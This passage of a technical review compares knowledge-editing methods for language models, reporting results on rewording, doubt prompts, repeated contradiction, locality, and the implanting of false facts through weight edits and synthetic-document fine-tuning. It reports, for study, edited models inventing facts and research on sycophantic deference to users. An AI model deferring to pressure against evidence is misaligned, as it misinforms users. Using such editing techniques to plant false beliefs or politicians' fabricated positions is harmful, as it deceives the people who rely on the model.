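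Zheng and colleagues did not test contradiction, but they measured how much of the original answer's probability remained after editing. Under IKE, that probability fell by more than half for 50.5 percent of facts, compared with 99.3 percent under ROME. IKE still made the new answer more probable than the original by an average of 91.7 percentage points, so the original answer's remaining probability would matter only if something weakened the prompt's influence.

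Keeping the original answer is useful when it was once true. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J a series of dated facts, such as successive holders of an office, and then asked about the earliest one. The right answer retained 88.0 percent of the probability it had when the fact was first added with IKE, which kept all the dated facts in the prompt, compared with 0.08 percent with ROME, which overwrote each fact with the next.

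When the prompt conflicts with the weights, a model may decline to answer rather than revert to its original answer. The MO-IKE team also tested Qwen2.5-7B with a retriever designed for ordinary document search. When the retrieved text contradicted what the model had learned in training, the model often replied that it could not determine the answer.

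## Six editors tested on rewording, added text and doubt

Most studies of knowledge editing compare similar methods, such as two closed-form editors. In 2024, Ma and colleagues gave the same prompts to six editors of different kinds, which remains the clearest side-by-side test. ROME and MEMIT solve for new weights, MEND rewrites a gradient, and KN looks for individual neurons that contribute to a fact and changes them. SERAC passes questions to a second model, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt.

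The models were Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards. Each run made one edit to the original model and tested it, so the scores don't reflect damage that builds up over many edits. The models answered in free text. A response counts towards accuracy if it contains the new answer, and towards reversion if it contains the original one.

### The prompts

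One edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, a large Persian reference work, from Persian to Russian. The direct prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The other prompts test the same fact in harder ways.

| Prompt | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | "An addition was constructed in 1917. Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in" |
| Cloze | A solved example, then a longer sentence about the dictionary with a blank where the language belongs |
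| Related text | About 300 words from the dictionary's Wikipedia entry, without the word "Persian", then the direct prompt |
| Noisy text | The entry on a random other subject, then the related text and the direct prompt |
| Pronoun | Related text, then "The language of it is" |
| Doubt | The direct prompt and the new answer, then an objection and a request to answer again |

The equivalent prompt comes from CounterFact. It has an unrelated sentence before the subject, so it isn't a pure rewording. For the cloze and pronoun prompts, Ma and colleagues used Vicuna-33B, another chat model, to write the longer sentences and choose the pronouns.

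They also tested the related and noisy text as dialogue. For ROME, MEMIT, SERAC and IKE, accuracy on direct questions after a dialogue was within 7 points of accuracy after the matching plain text, so the format seems to matter little.

### Accuracy on CounterFact

The table gives accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Prompt | KN | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
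| Direct | 2.3 | 55.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Equivalent | 1.6 | 9.6 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Cloze | 1.0 | 2.5 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Related text | 1.7 | 13.7 | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Noisy text | 1.8 | 12.4 | 51.7 | 79.9 | 42.2 | 98.3 |
| Related text, pronoun | 1.0 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Doubt | 0.8 | 9.8 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

KN almost never produced the new answer, so its results show roughly how a barely edited model responds. The model edited with KN gave the original answer to 32.8 percent of equivalent prompts and 50.8 percent of direct prompts preceded by related text. An encyclopedia entry evidently helps the model recall the original fact even when it omits that fact. With ROME, the model reverted to the original answer on 2.2 percent of equivalent prompts and 26.3 percent of direct prompts preceded by related text. Ma and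 colleagues conclude that editing suppresses the original answer without erasing it.

The scoring overstates IKE's success because it counts a response as correct even if it also contains the original answer. On cloze questions, IKE's accuracy was 97.8 percent and its reversion rate was 16.8 percent. These add up to 114.6 percent, so at least 14.6 percent of the responses contained both answers.

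The test also doesn't measure locality. On the same Llama 2 model, *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports that IKE preserved only 34 percent of answers outside the edit's scope, compared with 91 percent for ROME and 94 percent for MEMIT. Some of IKE's success with reworded questions may therefore come from a tendency to give the new answer to almost any question.

### Why each editor fails where it does

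Text before the subject's name changes the key that ROME and MEMIT rely on, and related text can also favour the original answer directly. Related text reduced MEMIT's performance much less than ROME's. In this experiment MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8, whereas ROME edited only layer 5, so a passage that weakens the edit in one layer may leave enough of it in the others. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

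Pronouns hurt both editors more. The question "The language of it is" lacks the edited key, because the token "it" has its own key. The dictionary's name still appears in the passage above, but the model has to connect the pronoun to that name and carry the new answer over from there.

Changes to the prompt also do more damage together than their separate effects would predict. When a cloze question followed related text, ROME fell to 24.7 percent and MEMIT to 43.9 percent. If the cloze format and the related text acted independently, ROME would have scored about 37 percent (0.667 × 0.557) and MEMIT about 60 percent.

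SERAC handled 97.9 percent of equivalent prompts but only 1.4 percent of cloze questions. Its classifier did not recognise a sentence with a blank as a question about a stored edit, so the original model answered instead. Ma and colleagues suggest that SERAC could match IKE if its classifier were perfect, but their scores cannot establish that. SERAC's second model had only 160 million parameters and received few of the cloze questions, so its ability to answer them is unknown.

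MEND scored only 55.6 percent on the direct prompt and less than a fifth of that on equivalent prompts. It is trained to generalise only to paraphrases like those in its training set, which explains some of the drop. But MEND also failed on nearly half of the exact wordings, so it may have been poorly trained in this experiment, and the result is weak evidence against meta-learned editors in general.

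IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, where an objection can compete with it. In the doubt test, IKE's accuracy fell to 1.3 percent and its reversion rate reached 49.3 percent, almost the same as KN's 49.1 percent. After the objection, the model behaved as if it had not been effectively edited.

### Where in-context editing stops generalising

Ma and colleagues found that IKE was generally the most robust method except in the doubt tests. The zsRE results, again for the 7-billion-parameter model, show the extent of this pattern.

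| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 76.5 | 78.5 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| Cloze | 35.1 | 37.5 | 2.1 | 92.7 |
| Related text | 20.9 | 40.3 | 78.0 | 93.9 |
| Noisy text | 20.1 | 33.5 | 20.5 | 73.5 |
| Noisy text, cloze | 12.5 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 33.0 |
| Doubt | 40.1 | 47.3 | 20.0 | 7.4 |

IKE scores highest on every prompt except doubt, but an edit is not robust if the model gives the new answer only a third of the time. One likely reason is that IKE's 16 demonstrations show short questions with short answers, and none resembles filling in a blank in a long sentence after several hundred words about two subjects. On CounterFact, IKE scored between 74.7 and 79.4 percent on cloze questions after noisy text or a conversation. Its score of 98.3 percent on cloze questions after related text alone is so much higher that it may be an error.

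When accuracy fell on zsRE, edited models did not always revert to their original answers. After a conversation about the subject, models edited with ROME gave the new answer to 15.1 percent of direct questions and the original answer to 0.8 percent, so at least 84 percent of their responses contained neither.

To test whether true updates behave differently from counterfactual ones, Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023 from the MQuAKE-T dataset. IKE gave the new answer to 96.9 percent of direct questions after related text and 55.7 percent of cloze questions, but to only 2.1 percent under doubt. ROME scored 46.3 percent under doubt and MEMIT 42.7 percent. IKE was again far behind the other two under doubt, so its weakness does not depend on the new fact being false.

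Model size had mixed effects. On CounterFact with the 13-billion-parameter model, MEMIT's accuracy fell to 85.8 percent on direct prompts and to 55.9 percent after related text. Under doubt, however, its accuracy rose from 24.2 to 58.7 percent, and ROME's rose from 16.9 to 44.8 percent. Ma and colleagues mention the decline but not the improvement. They did not report IKE's results on the larger model, so the evidence for its collapse under doubt comes only from small models.

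### Fine-tuning on the same prompts

An appendix adds two fine-tuning baselines on 1,000 CounterFact edits. Both train a single layer, number 21 of 32, for 25 steps. FT-L reached only 55.9 percent on direct prompts, but FT-M, which uses the ordinary next-token loss, did much better:

| Prompt | FT-M accuracy | FT-M reversion | MEMIT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100.0 | not measured | 99.9 |
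| Equivalent | 70.5 | 7.2 | 78.2 |
| Cloze | 61.6 | 15.6 | 73.4 |
| Related text | 90.6 | 11.4 | 81.2 |
| Related text, pronoun | 85.7 | 12.2 | 39.6 |
| Doubt | 7.1 | 42.7 | 24.2 |

The striking result is that replacing the subject's name with "it" lowers FT-M's score only slightly. FT-M trains the weights on the tokens from which the model predicts the answer, so it does not rely on a key at the subject's name. This could make the edit spread to unrelated prompts. A model that has learned to write "Russian" after any sentence about a language would also score well here. The table has no locality score for FT-M, so it does not show whether the edit is robust or indiscriminate.

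### Fifty conversations with edited models

Ma and colleagues also tested how well edits hold up in conversation. They used MEMIT to make 50 counterfactual edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time, and kept only edits that worked. GPT-4 then played the user for up to five turns, and people read the transcripts.

In 38 percent of the conversations, the model gave the new answer and later reverted to the original. In another 22 percent, it denied what it had said about the new answer but did not settle on either answer. The readers also found invented facts in 78 percent of the conversations. In 16 percent, the model said a real person or thing was fictional. For example, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character.

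These figures do not estimate how often an ordinary user would see a reversion, because GPT-4 had instructions to detect confusion by asking about the fact indirectly. For example, if an edit had made Michael Jordan a baseball player, GPT-4 could ask about "the king of basketball" and finish by asking which of the two sports Jordan played, a question that names the original answer. The sample is also small, and 19 reversions in 50 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 52 percent.

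How often the edited model invented facts is even harder to interpret, since Llama-2-7B-chat also invents facts without editing, and Ma and colleagues did not run the same conversations with the unedited model. The reversions are better evidence because the model had already given the new answer in the same conversation.

### Well-known facts are harder to edit

Ma and colleagues used three measures of the edited facts' popularity: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the answer. The third is meant to capture how strongly the subject and answer are associated.

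Accuracy on direct prompts stayed high at every level of popularity. On equivalent prompts, ROME's accuracy for the most popular facts was about 14 points below average when popularity was measured by page views, 21 points by links and 9 points by connecting paths. MEMIT's was 11, 13 and 7 points below average. Tests on obscure subjects therefore overstate how well edits to famous ones survive rewording.

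However, popularity is only a rough guide to which facts a model can recall. Within most relation types, its correlation with the unedited model's ability to recall the fact was 0.1 to 0.3.

The model's weak knowledge of the original facts also limits how much reversion the test can detect. Before editing, Llama-2-7B-chat completed 31.8 percent of CounterFact's direct prompts with the original answer, and 57.0 percent when it saw demonstrations first. A reversion rate of 49 percent under doubt is therefore close to the most the model's memory could produce.

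### Trial repairs

Ma and colleagues tried four repairs on ROME, using 1,000 CounterFact edits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Repair | Cloze | Related text | Pronoun | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 55.6 | 21.0 | 16.9 |
| Compute the edit with related text in front | 70.6 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Edited model restates the question first | 41.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 75.5 |
| GLM-4 restates the question first | 70.4 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 51.3 |
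| Edited model replaces pronouns first | 66.7 | 62.6 | 36.8 | 16.9 |

ROME usually computes an edit with short openings placed before the prompt. Also using passages and dialogues as openings helped most when the test used similar text, but it did not make the edits more robust to doubt. CoRE later developed the same idea.

Restating the question has a larger effect. The edited model, or the separate chat model GLM-4, first restates the question in the whole prompt, for example as "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The edited model then answers with that restatement in its context. For ROME, this puts the subject's name back into wording very close to that of the edit.

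The gain under doubt, from 16.9 to 75.5 percent, needs more caution. The instructions for restating include a solved example in which a user doubts the new answer, in the same words as one of the test prompts, and the solution drops the objection. The edited model has therefore learned to ignore a particular form of objection without assessing it, and it would ignore a valid correction in the same way.

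### The doubt prompts, repeated and taken apart

Ma and colleagues give a single score for their two doubt prompts, a vague one and one that names the original answer. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, reused both prompts on 150 CounterFact edits and scored each separately.

SAKE itself leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it answers. To make an edit, it proceeds as follows:

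1. A language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the edited statement.
2. SAKE records the model's final-layer state for each paraphrase, once in prompts that lead to the original answer and once with instructions that make the model give the new one.
3. It fits a linear map, m(h) = Ah + b, that gives the first set of states the same average and spread as the second.
4. When a new prompt lies close enough to the paraphrases, SAKE applies the map to the final state before the model chooses its next token.

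For comparison, the team tested ROME and ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector to the model's state, as well as an in-context baseline that puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the prompt. They gave ActAdd the same closeness test. The table shows how often each method produced the new answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, vague | Llama 2 7B, names original | GPT-2 XL, vague | GPT-2 XL, names original |
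|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.3 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 |
| In-context | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| ActAdd | 82.7 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| SAKE | 92.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Even without demonstrations, the in-context baseline fails here with both prompts, as IKE did. ActAdd's high scores suggest that SAKE's mathematics is not the main reason it withstands objections. SAKE acts on the final layer, after the model has processed the objection, and overrides the answer the model was about to give. The content of the objection therefore hardly matters, as long as the prompt counts as close to the edit.

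In March 2026, *The Anatomy of an Edit* repeated both prompts on 120 edits with the same two models. On Llama 2, ROME gave the new answer to 3 percent of vague prompts and 41 percent of those that named the original answer. The figures were 12 and 54 percent for MEMIT, and 0 and 5 percent for IKE. On GPT-2 XL, ROME and MEMIT again did worse when the prompt named the original answer.

The pattern on Llama 2 is surprising, because a model should revert to the original answer more easily when the prompt supplies it. The structure of the prompts may explain this. The vague prompt includes a statement that the right answer is something else, so a model that follows it cannot repeat the new answer. Scialanga and colleagues add that this prompt often makes models repeat their input. The prompt with the original answer ends by restating the edited question, so the subject's name, which triggers the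 weight edit, appears close to the point where the model answers.

Both prompts also begin with the new answer, which the model can copy. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, fine-tuned Llama 2 gave the new answer to 45 percent of plain prompts, but to 66 percent of prompts that named the original answer and then conceded it. A stronger memory of the edit is very unlikely to explain the increase.

### Newer models

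Neither repeat used a newer model, so the near-total failure of in-context editing on these two prompts is a finding about models from 2023 and earlier. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with related questions. It edits politicians' documented positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then asks why the model denies something "well-documented". The editors tested include ROME, fine-tuning and activation steering, but no in-context method. After one ROME edit, Mistral said that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then called this misleading and described a bill to ban assault weapons, although nobody had objected.

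Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often edited models contradict themselves in this way. On Llama-3.1-8B, across five weight editors, between 4.1 and 29.3 percent of answers to direct questions stated the new answer and then denied it. They also used a prompt that mentions both answers and asks for more about the subject, without claiming that either is right. When a failure on either prompt was counted, the rate reached nearly 30 percent for AlphaEdit and 47.3 percent for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. Newer models can therefore revert even when the user does not insist.

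They then placed the new answer at the start of an unedited model's reply and let it continue. Qwen2.5-7B went on to refute the statement 95.6 percent of the time. When the prompt also contained an invented explanation, such as a diplomatic agreement moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6 percent.

Li and colleagues treat the forced reply as an ideal edit and conclude that overwriting isolated facts is inherently flawed. But the forced reply is not an edit, because all of the model's knowledge still supports the original answer, and a well-informed model should contradict a false statement. The effect of the explanation is more informative because it shows that the model responds to reasons, though it does not show good judgement, since the reasons were fictional.

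Results vary too much across models to support a single conclusion. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested four open models and found that some gave stable answers under repeated questioning, while the answers of others fluctuated noticeably.

### Firmness and openness to correction need separate tests

Every objection in the doubt test contradicts the edit, so the test rewards a model only for keeping the edited answer. A model that never changed its answer, whatever the evidence, would get a perfect score. The problem is worse on CounterFact, where the objections are true. A user who insists that the Dehkhoda Dictionary is in Persian is right, and a model counted as robust misinforms that user.

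Suppose a model edited with editor X keeps the new answer after 95 percent of bare objections and 90 percent of corrections backed by good evidence. With editor Y, it keeps the answer after 70 percent of bare objections and 20 percent of supported corrections. The doubt test ranks X far above Y, even though good evidence lowers the rate by only 5 points with X and by 50 with Y.

Models like X exist even without editing. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave current frontier models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim was correct in half of the cases. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. Opus would score much better on a test of resistance to users, but it also rarely adopted claims that the prompt credited to a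 reliable authority, such as a textbook or an expert. It adopted those 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet.

The difference between Opus and Sonnet might be due to differences in how confident the models are in their own answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed the behaviour of individual models, for instance with instructions not to defer to the user. These instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources. For frontier models, the reduction in deference to the user and the reduction in acceptance of trustworthy claims had a correlation of 0.87. An editor that makes its new answers resist objections could easily have the same side effect, and the doubt test would measure the resistance but not the side effect.

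Editing can also disturb a model's judgement about facts that no edit touched. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, showed edited models passages that contradicted what they remembered, and measured

M = log P(answer in the passage) − log P(remembered answer).

A high M means the model follows the passage. The passages reported a genuine update, made a plain false claim, or made a false claim backed by an unsupported appeal to authority. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious form of LoRA, the median M for plain false claims fell by 8.47, so the model had become more resistant to them. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the median rose by 1.69, so the model had become easier to mislead.

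When Anand gave the models a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one together, editing lowered accuracy from 59.2 percent to 47.1 percent with LoRA and 45.4 percent with MEMIT. Every question in this test had conflicting documents, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use. In a test with only false claims, the LoRA model's tendency to stick to its answers would have looked like an improvement.

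Benchmarks for unedited models have similar gaps. SycEval challenges a model's answers and counts every change between right and wrong as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this total combines accepting a valid correction with giving in to pressure, although SycEval also reports the two separately. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds that such benchmarks don't vary whether the challenge names an answer. Ma and colleagues did vary this, but their two prompts also differ in the scripted apology and in where the question appears, so the effect of naming the original answer remains unclear.

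A better test of an edit would keep the wording constant and change one thing at a time: whether the objection names an answer, whether it offers evidence, and whether that evidence is good. It would also need true edits, not just counterfactual ones, so that keeping the edited answer is sometimes correct. Even then, keeping the answer would not prove that the model has learned the fact. In the negation tests in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models gave the new answer even when the sentence ruled it out. A model that does this could keep its answer through any number of objections without taking them into account.

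## Seven editors tested on verified errors and repeated contradiction

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first posted October 2024) presents HalluEditBench, a benchmark that edits only facts the model gets wrong. It replaces each false answer with the true one, then has a simulated user mistakenly deny the correction up to ten times.

### Facts the model gets wrong

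Older datasets include many facts that the model already gets right. Before editing, Llama 2 7B scored 37.5 percent on zsRE, 47.4 percent on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61.4 percent on WikiBio. ROME's score of 95.9 percent on WikiBio is therefore a gain of about 35 points. In HalluEditBench, every model starts at zero on the questions used for the edits.

To build the benchmark, Huang and colleagues took 143,557 triples from Wikidata and removed those with more than one right answer, such as which country Canada has diplomatic relations with. They turned the rest into questions and asked the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Each model got between 12,619 and 14,366 questions wrong. The team drew about 2,000 of these errors per model, covering 26 topics in 9 domains such as health, business and geography.

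In one of its errors, Llama 3 named Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The edit changes the answer to El Cerro del Aripo, and five measures test the result. GPT-4o wrote most of the additional questions, and the team checked them by hand.

| Measure | Example | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" | The new answer |
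| Generalisation | "Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" | The right answer, here "No" |
| Portability | A question about the mountain range that contains the highest point | The right answer, here the Northern Range |
| Locality | A question about the country's capital | The same answer as before the edit |
| Robustness | An objection, then a question asking whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point | "Yes" |

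A model that scores zero on one wording of a question may still have learned the fact, since the unedited models answered some of the generalisation questions correctly. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found the same on zsRE. They used facts for which Llama 3 8B's answer had differed from the reference. When a multiple-choice question offered both answers, the unedited model picked the reference answer 33.7 percent of the time. Some edits in HalluEditBench may therefore only strengthen an answer that the model had already partly learned, which is easier than replacing a fact it has learned well.

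### Success on the edited question

Huang and colleagues tested FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and ICE. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt without the demonstrations that IKE adds. The general order of efficacy, from highest to lowest, was GRACE, ICE, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. With Llama 2, FT-M had scored between 99.98 and 100 percent on the three older datasets, but it scored about 60 percent in this test with both Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount.

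Huang and colleagues blame the older datasets, but scoring may also explain some of the drop. Scores on these datasets often come from teacher forcing, and if the older ones do, they overstate how often the model would give the edited answer by itself. Gu and colleagues scored one set of AlphaEdit edits both ways on the exact wording. Success was 96.2 percent with teacher forcing and 78.0 percent without it. The unedited model's score also fell, from 45.7 to 18.1 percent, so teacher forcing also inflates how much models seem to know before editing.

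GRACE's first place means little. The efficacy question is the one whose activation GRACE stored, so the lookup should succeed almost automatically.

### Only ICE clearly gains on other forms of the question

The generalisation questions come in five types: a rephrased question, a yes-or-no question whose answer is "Yes", another whose answer is "No", a multiple-choice question, and a reversed question, such as which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point. ICE clearly outperformed the unedited model on these questions. The other methods did only slightly better than the unedited model, or did worse.

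ICE adds a sentence to the prompt that contains everything needed to answer all five question types. The reversed question is particularly hard for ROME and MEMIT, whose edits work in only one direction. ICE also doesn't need a retriever to find the fact, an advantage it shares with IKE in published tests.

GRACE scored below the unedited model on every type of question. Missed lookups cannot explain this, because they would leave the score the same as the unedited model's. GRACE must have inserted stored values where they made answers worse. For example, the value that makes the model write "El Cerro del Aripo" could cause a wrong answer to a question whose answer should be "Yes".

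The locality results also suggest that GRACE matched too many questions. It had the lowest locality of the seven methods on Llama 2 and scored below 40 percent on the other two models, whereas nearly all unrelated answers would have stayed the same if it had rarely found a match. He and colleagues found the opposite on Llama 2, where paraphrases fell outside the radius around GRACE's entries. The prompt format may explain the difference. GRACE compares activations at the last token, and in a chat format every prompt can end with the same few formatting tokens, which may give unrelated questions similar activations.

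### Damage to other answers about the same subject

On Llama 3 and Mistral, only FT-M and ICE had overall locality above 40 percent. FT-M kept around 80 percent of answers on Mistral. ICE kept 60 percent on Llama 3, with scores ranging by domain from about 50 percent for art to nearly 80 percent for places.

These scores are much lower than ROME's usual results on CounterFact, partly because CounterFact tests neighbouring subjects, whereas HalluEditBench tests other facts about the edited subject. For ROME and MEMIT, the key at "Trinidad and Tobago" should be similar in questions about the highest point and the capital, so both questions receive much of the same shift towards "El Cerro del Aripo".

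The locality score probably also includes some harmless changes. One question is what type of vehicles Fiat is known for, and a model could change its answer from "small cars" to "compact cars" without losing any knowledge. But such changes would not explain why FT-M did so much better than the other weight editors on Mistral.

Portability questions require two to six reasoning steps. Most editors did worse on them than the unedited models, which ICE outperformed only marginally. The unedited models got some of these questions right despite failing the first step, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the final answers.

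Some of the questions also have the same answer with or without the edit. Llama 3 originally named "Vincenzo" as the founder of Fiat, and the edit changes this to Giovanni Agnelli. The two-step question asks for the founder's nationality. The correct answer is Italian, and the unedited model would probably give it too. The later steps, from Italy's capital to the Colosseum and the emperor Titus, build on that answer. Low portability is therefore better evidence of damage to the model than of a failure to reason from the new fact.

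### Ten rounds of contradiction

The robustness test begins with the original question. In each of the next ten rounds, the user says that the model's answer was wrong, then asks it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the new answer is correct. The score for each round is the percentage of "Yes" replies, and the efficacy score is used for round zero.

On Llama 2, every method's score dropped sharply over the rounds. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly high and almost level through all ten rounds. ICE and GRACE had low robustness despite their high efficacy. LoRA also did badly, so storing a fact in the weights does not guarantee that the model will keep stating it when contradicted.

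ICE's result fits IKE's near-total failure in the single-turn doubt test. It extends that finding to two models from 2024 and to true corrections. The difference between Llama 2 and the newer models also shows that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of editor. An editor that looks fragile on Llama 2 may look robust on Llama 3.

ROME and MEMIT may have held up because each message repeats the subject's name, which triggers the edit again. With ICE, the added sentence has to compete with a growing number of objections.

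A steady score over ten rounds is also much weaker evidence than a steady score over ten separate conversations would be, because the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation. A model that says "Yes" in the first round can copy that answer in the second.

### What a "Yes" can show

The correct answer to every robustness question is "Yes", so a model that has started answering "Yes" to everything would score 100 percent. Ma and colleagues' doubt prompts are stricter because the model has to write out the new answer rather than just agree to it.

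An agreeable model could also fail the test, because its reply would depend little on what it has learned about the mountain. The first sentence of the message implies that El Cerro del Aripo is wrong, if that is what the model answered, and the second offers it as a possible answer. A model that defers to the first sentence says "No", while one that tends to confirm whatever a question proposes says "Yes".

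The score can also rise because an edit failed. Huang and colleagues do not say that they excluded failed edits from this test. If the edited model still answers "Pierrepont Hill", the user's objection is correct, and the next sentence gives the right answer. Suppose an editor succeeds on 60 of 100 facts, and the model abandons half of those 60 after the objection. If it accepts the user's hint in 36 of the 40 failed cases, the score is 30 + 36 = 66 percent, higher than the efficacy score of 60 percent.

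GRACE's low score is hard to interpret for a different reason. An objection followed by a yes-or-no question differs from the question that GRACE stored, so GRACE may find no match, or it may insert a value meant to produce the name of a mountain. In either case, it can fail to answer "Yes" even if the objection had no effect. GRACE's poor results on plain yes-or-no questions make this explanation likely.

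The benchmark already contains most of what a better measure would need. One of the generalisation questions is the robustness question without the objection, so comparing the two would separate the effect of the objection from that of the format. Asking the same question about Pierrepont Hill after the objection would show how often the model says "Yes" to a wrong answer.

Without these controls, the locality scores are a reason for caution about ROME and MEMIT. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the two models where their edits seemed firm, these editors changed more than 60 percent of the answers to other questions about the edited subjects. A model that connects Trinidad and Tobago with El Cerro del Aripo regardless of the question would produce both the apparent firmness and the changed answers. The model may instead have learned the correction properly and been damaged elsewhere, but the count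 of "Yes" replies cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Later tests that judge the whole reply

Cao and colleagues modelled several of their question types on HalluEditBench but scored the challenged answers differently. Their edits reverse politicians' documented positions, so they are false, unlike those in HalluEditBench. GPT-4.1 scores the full reply 0 if it does not clearly state the new position, 1 if it states the position without consistent evidence, and 2 if it states the position with supporting evidence. The table gives average scores. The last column covers the same politician's position on a different issue, where 2 means the model still gives the original position with supporting evidence.

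| Model and editor | Direct question | After a challenge | Other issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FT-M | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ROME | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, LoRA | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, FT-M | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

ROME was again the firmest of these editors, which suggests that its result in HalluEditBench does not come only from counting "Yes" answers. It also did severe damage again, and hardly any of the politicians' other positions survived. Before editing, Llama 3.1 had scored 1.73 on those other issues and Mistral 1.42. LoRA was nearly as firm as ROME on Llama 3.1, but not on Mistral.

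FT-M, which had the best locality in HalluEditBench, did almost as badly as the others here, even on the same Mistral model. Cao and colleagues use nearly the same sentence for the edit and for the locality question, changing only the issue. FT-M may have taught the model how to answer that kind of sentence, which would do less harm to its answers to the more varied questions in HalluEditBench.

The edits weakened further when Cao and colleagues continued the conversation with reworded challenges. By contrast, the scores of ROME and MEMIT stayed level over ten rounds. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model has less chance to repeat its previous reply when the user rewords the objection.

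Short answers also made the edits look stronger. After ROME edits to Llama 3.1, the model chose the new position in 94.5 percent of multiple-choice questions when it had to reply with a single letter. When it had to analyse the evidence briefly first, it both chose the new position and supported it in the analysis in only 33.0 percent. For FT-M, the figures were 81.7 and 9.1 percent. HalluEditBench requires a "Yes" or "No" answer in every round, so the model has little opportunity to recall anything that contradicts the edit. However, because the benchmark's corrections are true, a model that reasons about them might instead find support for the new answer.

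Cao and colleagues then tried to make the edits more convincing. They edited the model once, prompted it to produce evidence for the new position, and edited it again with both the position and the invented evidence. With ROME, the score after a challenge rose from 0.91 to 1.21 on Llama 3.1 and from 0.98 to 1.05 on Mistral. Some of this rise comes from the scoring, which gives an extra point for supporting evidence. With FT-M, the method helped on Llama 3.1 but made no difference on Mistral.

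Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and contradicted them with whole passages. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions that included the original and the new answer. The multiple-choice format alone changed how the editors compared. With RLEdit, a meta-learned editor, the model wrote the new answer 72.5 percent of the time but chose it only 41.9 percent of the time, not far above the unedited model's 33.7 percent. With AlphaEdit, the two figures were almost equal, at 78.0 and 79.4 percent.

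When a passage supporting the original answer came before the question, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.0 percent for the unedited model. The test favours reversion, because Gu and colleagues had the unedited model write these passages and kept only those after which it repeated its original answer. When the passage argued for a third answer, the edited model chose the new answer 53.6 percent of the time. ROME and MEMIT belong to the same family as AlphaEdit, so although their edits hold when a user only says "wrong", they may not hold against a document that argues for the original answer.

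## False facts implanted by three methods and then challenged

The experiments described so far changed one answer at a time. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted a false story with dates, causes and consequences in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation), AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. They then tested whether each model used the false fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, and whether it kept the fact when someone disputed it.

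### Four grades of plausibility

The team sorted 24 false facts into four grades by how strongly the model's training contradicts them. The cutoff is the date the training data ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | Basic science |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
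| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 | News reports of the amendment's defeat |
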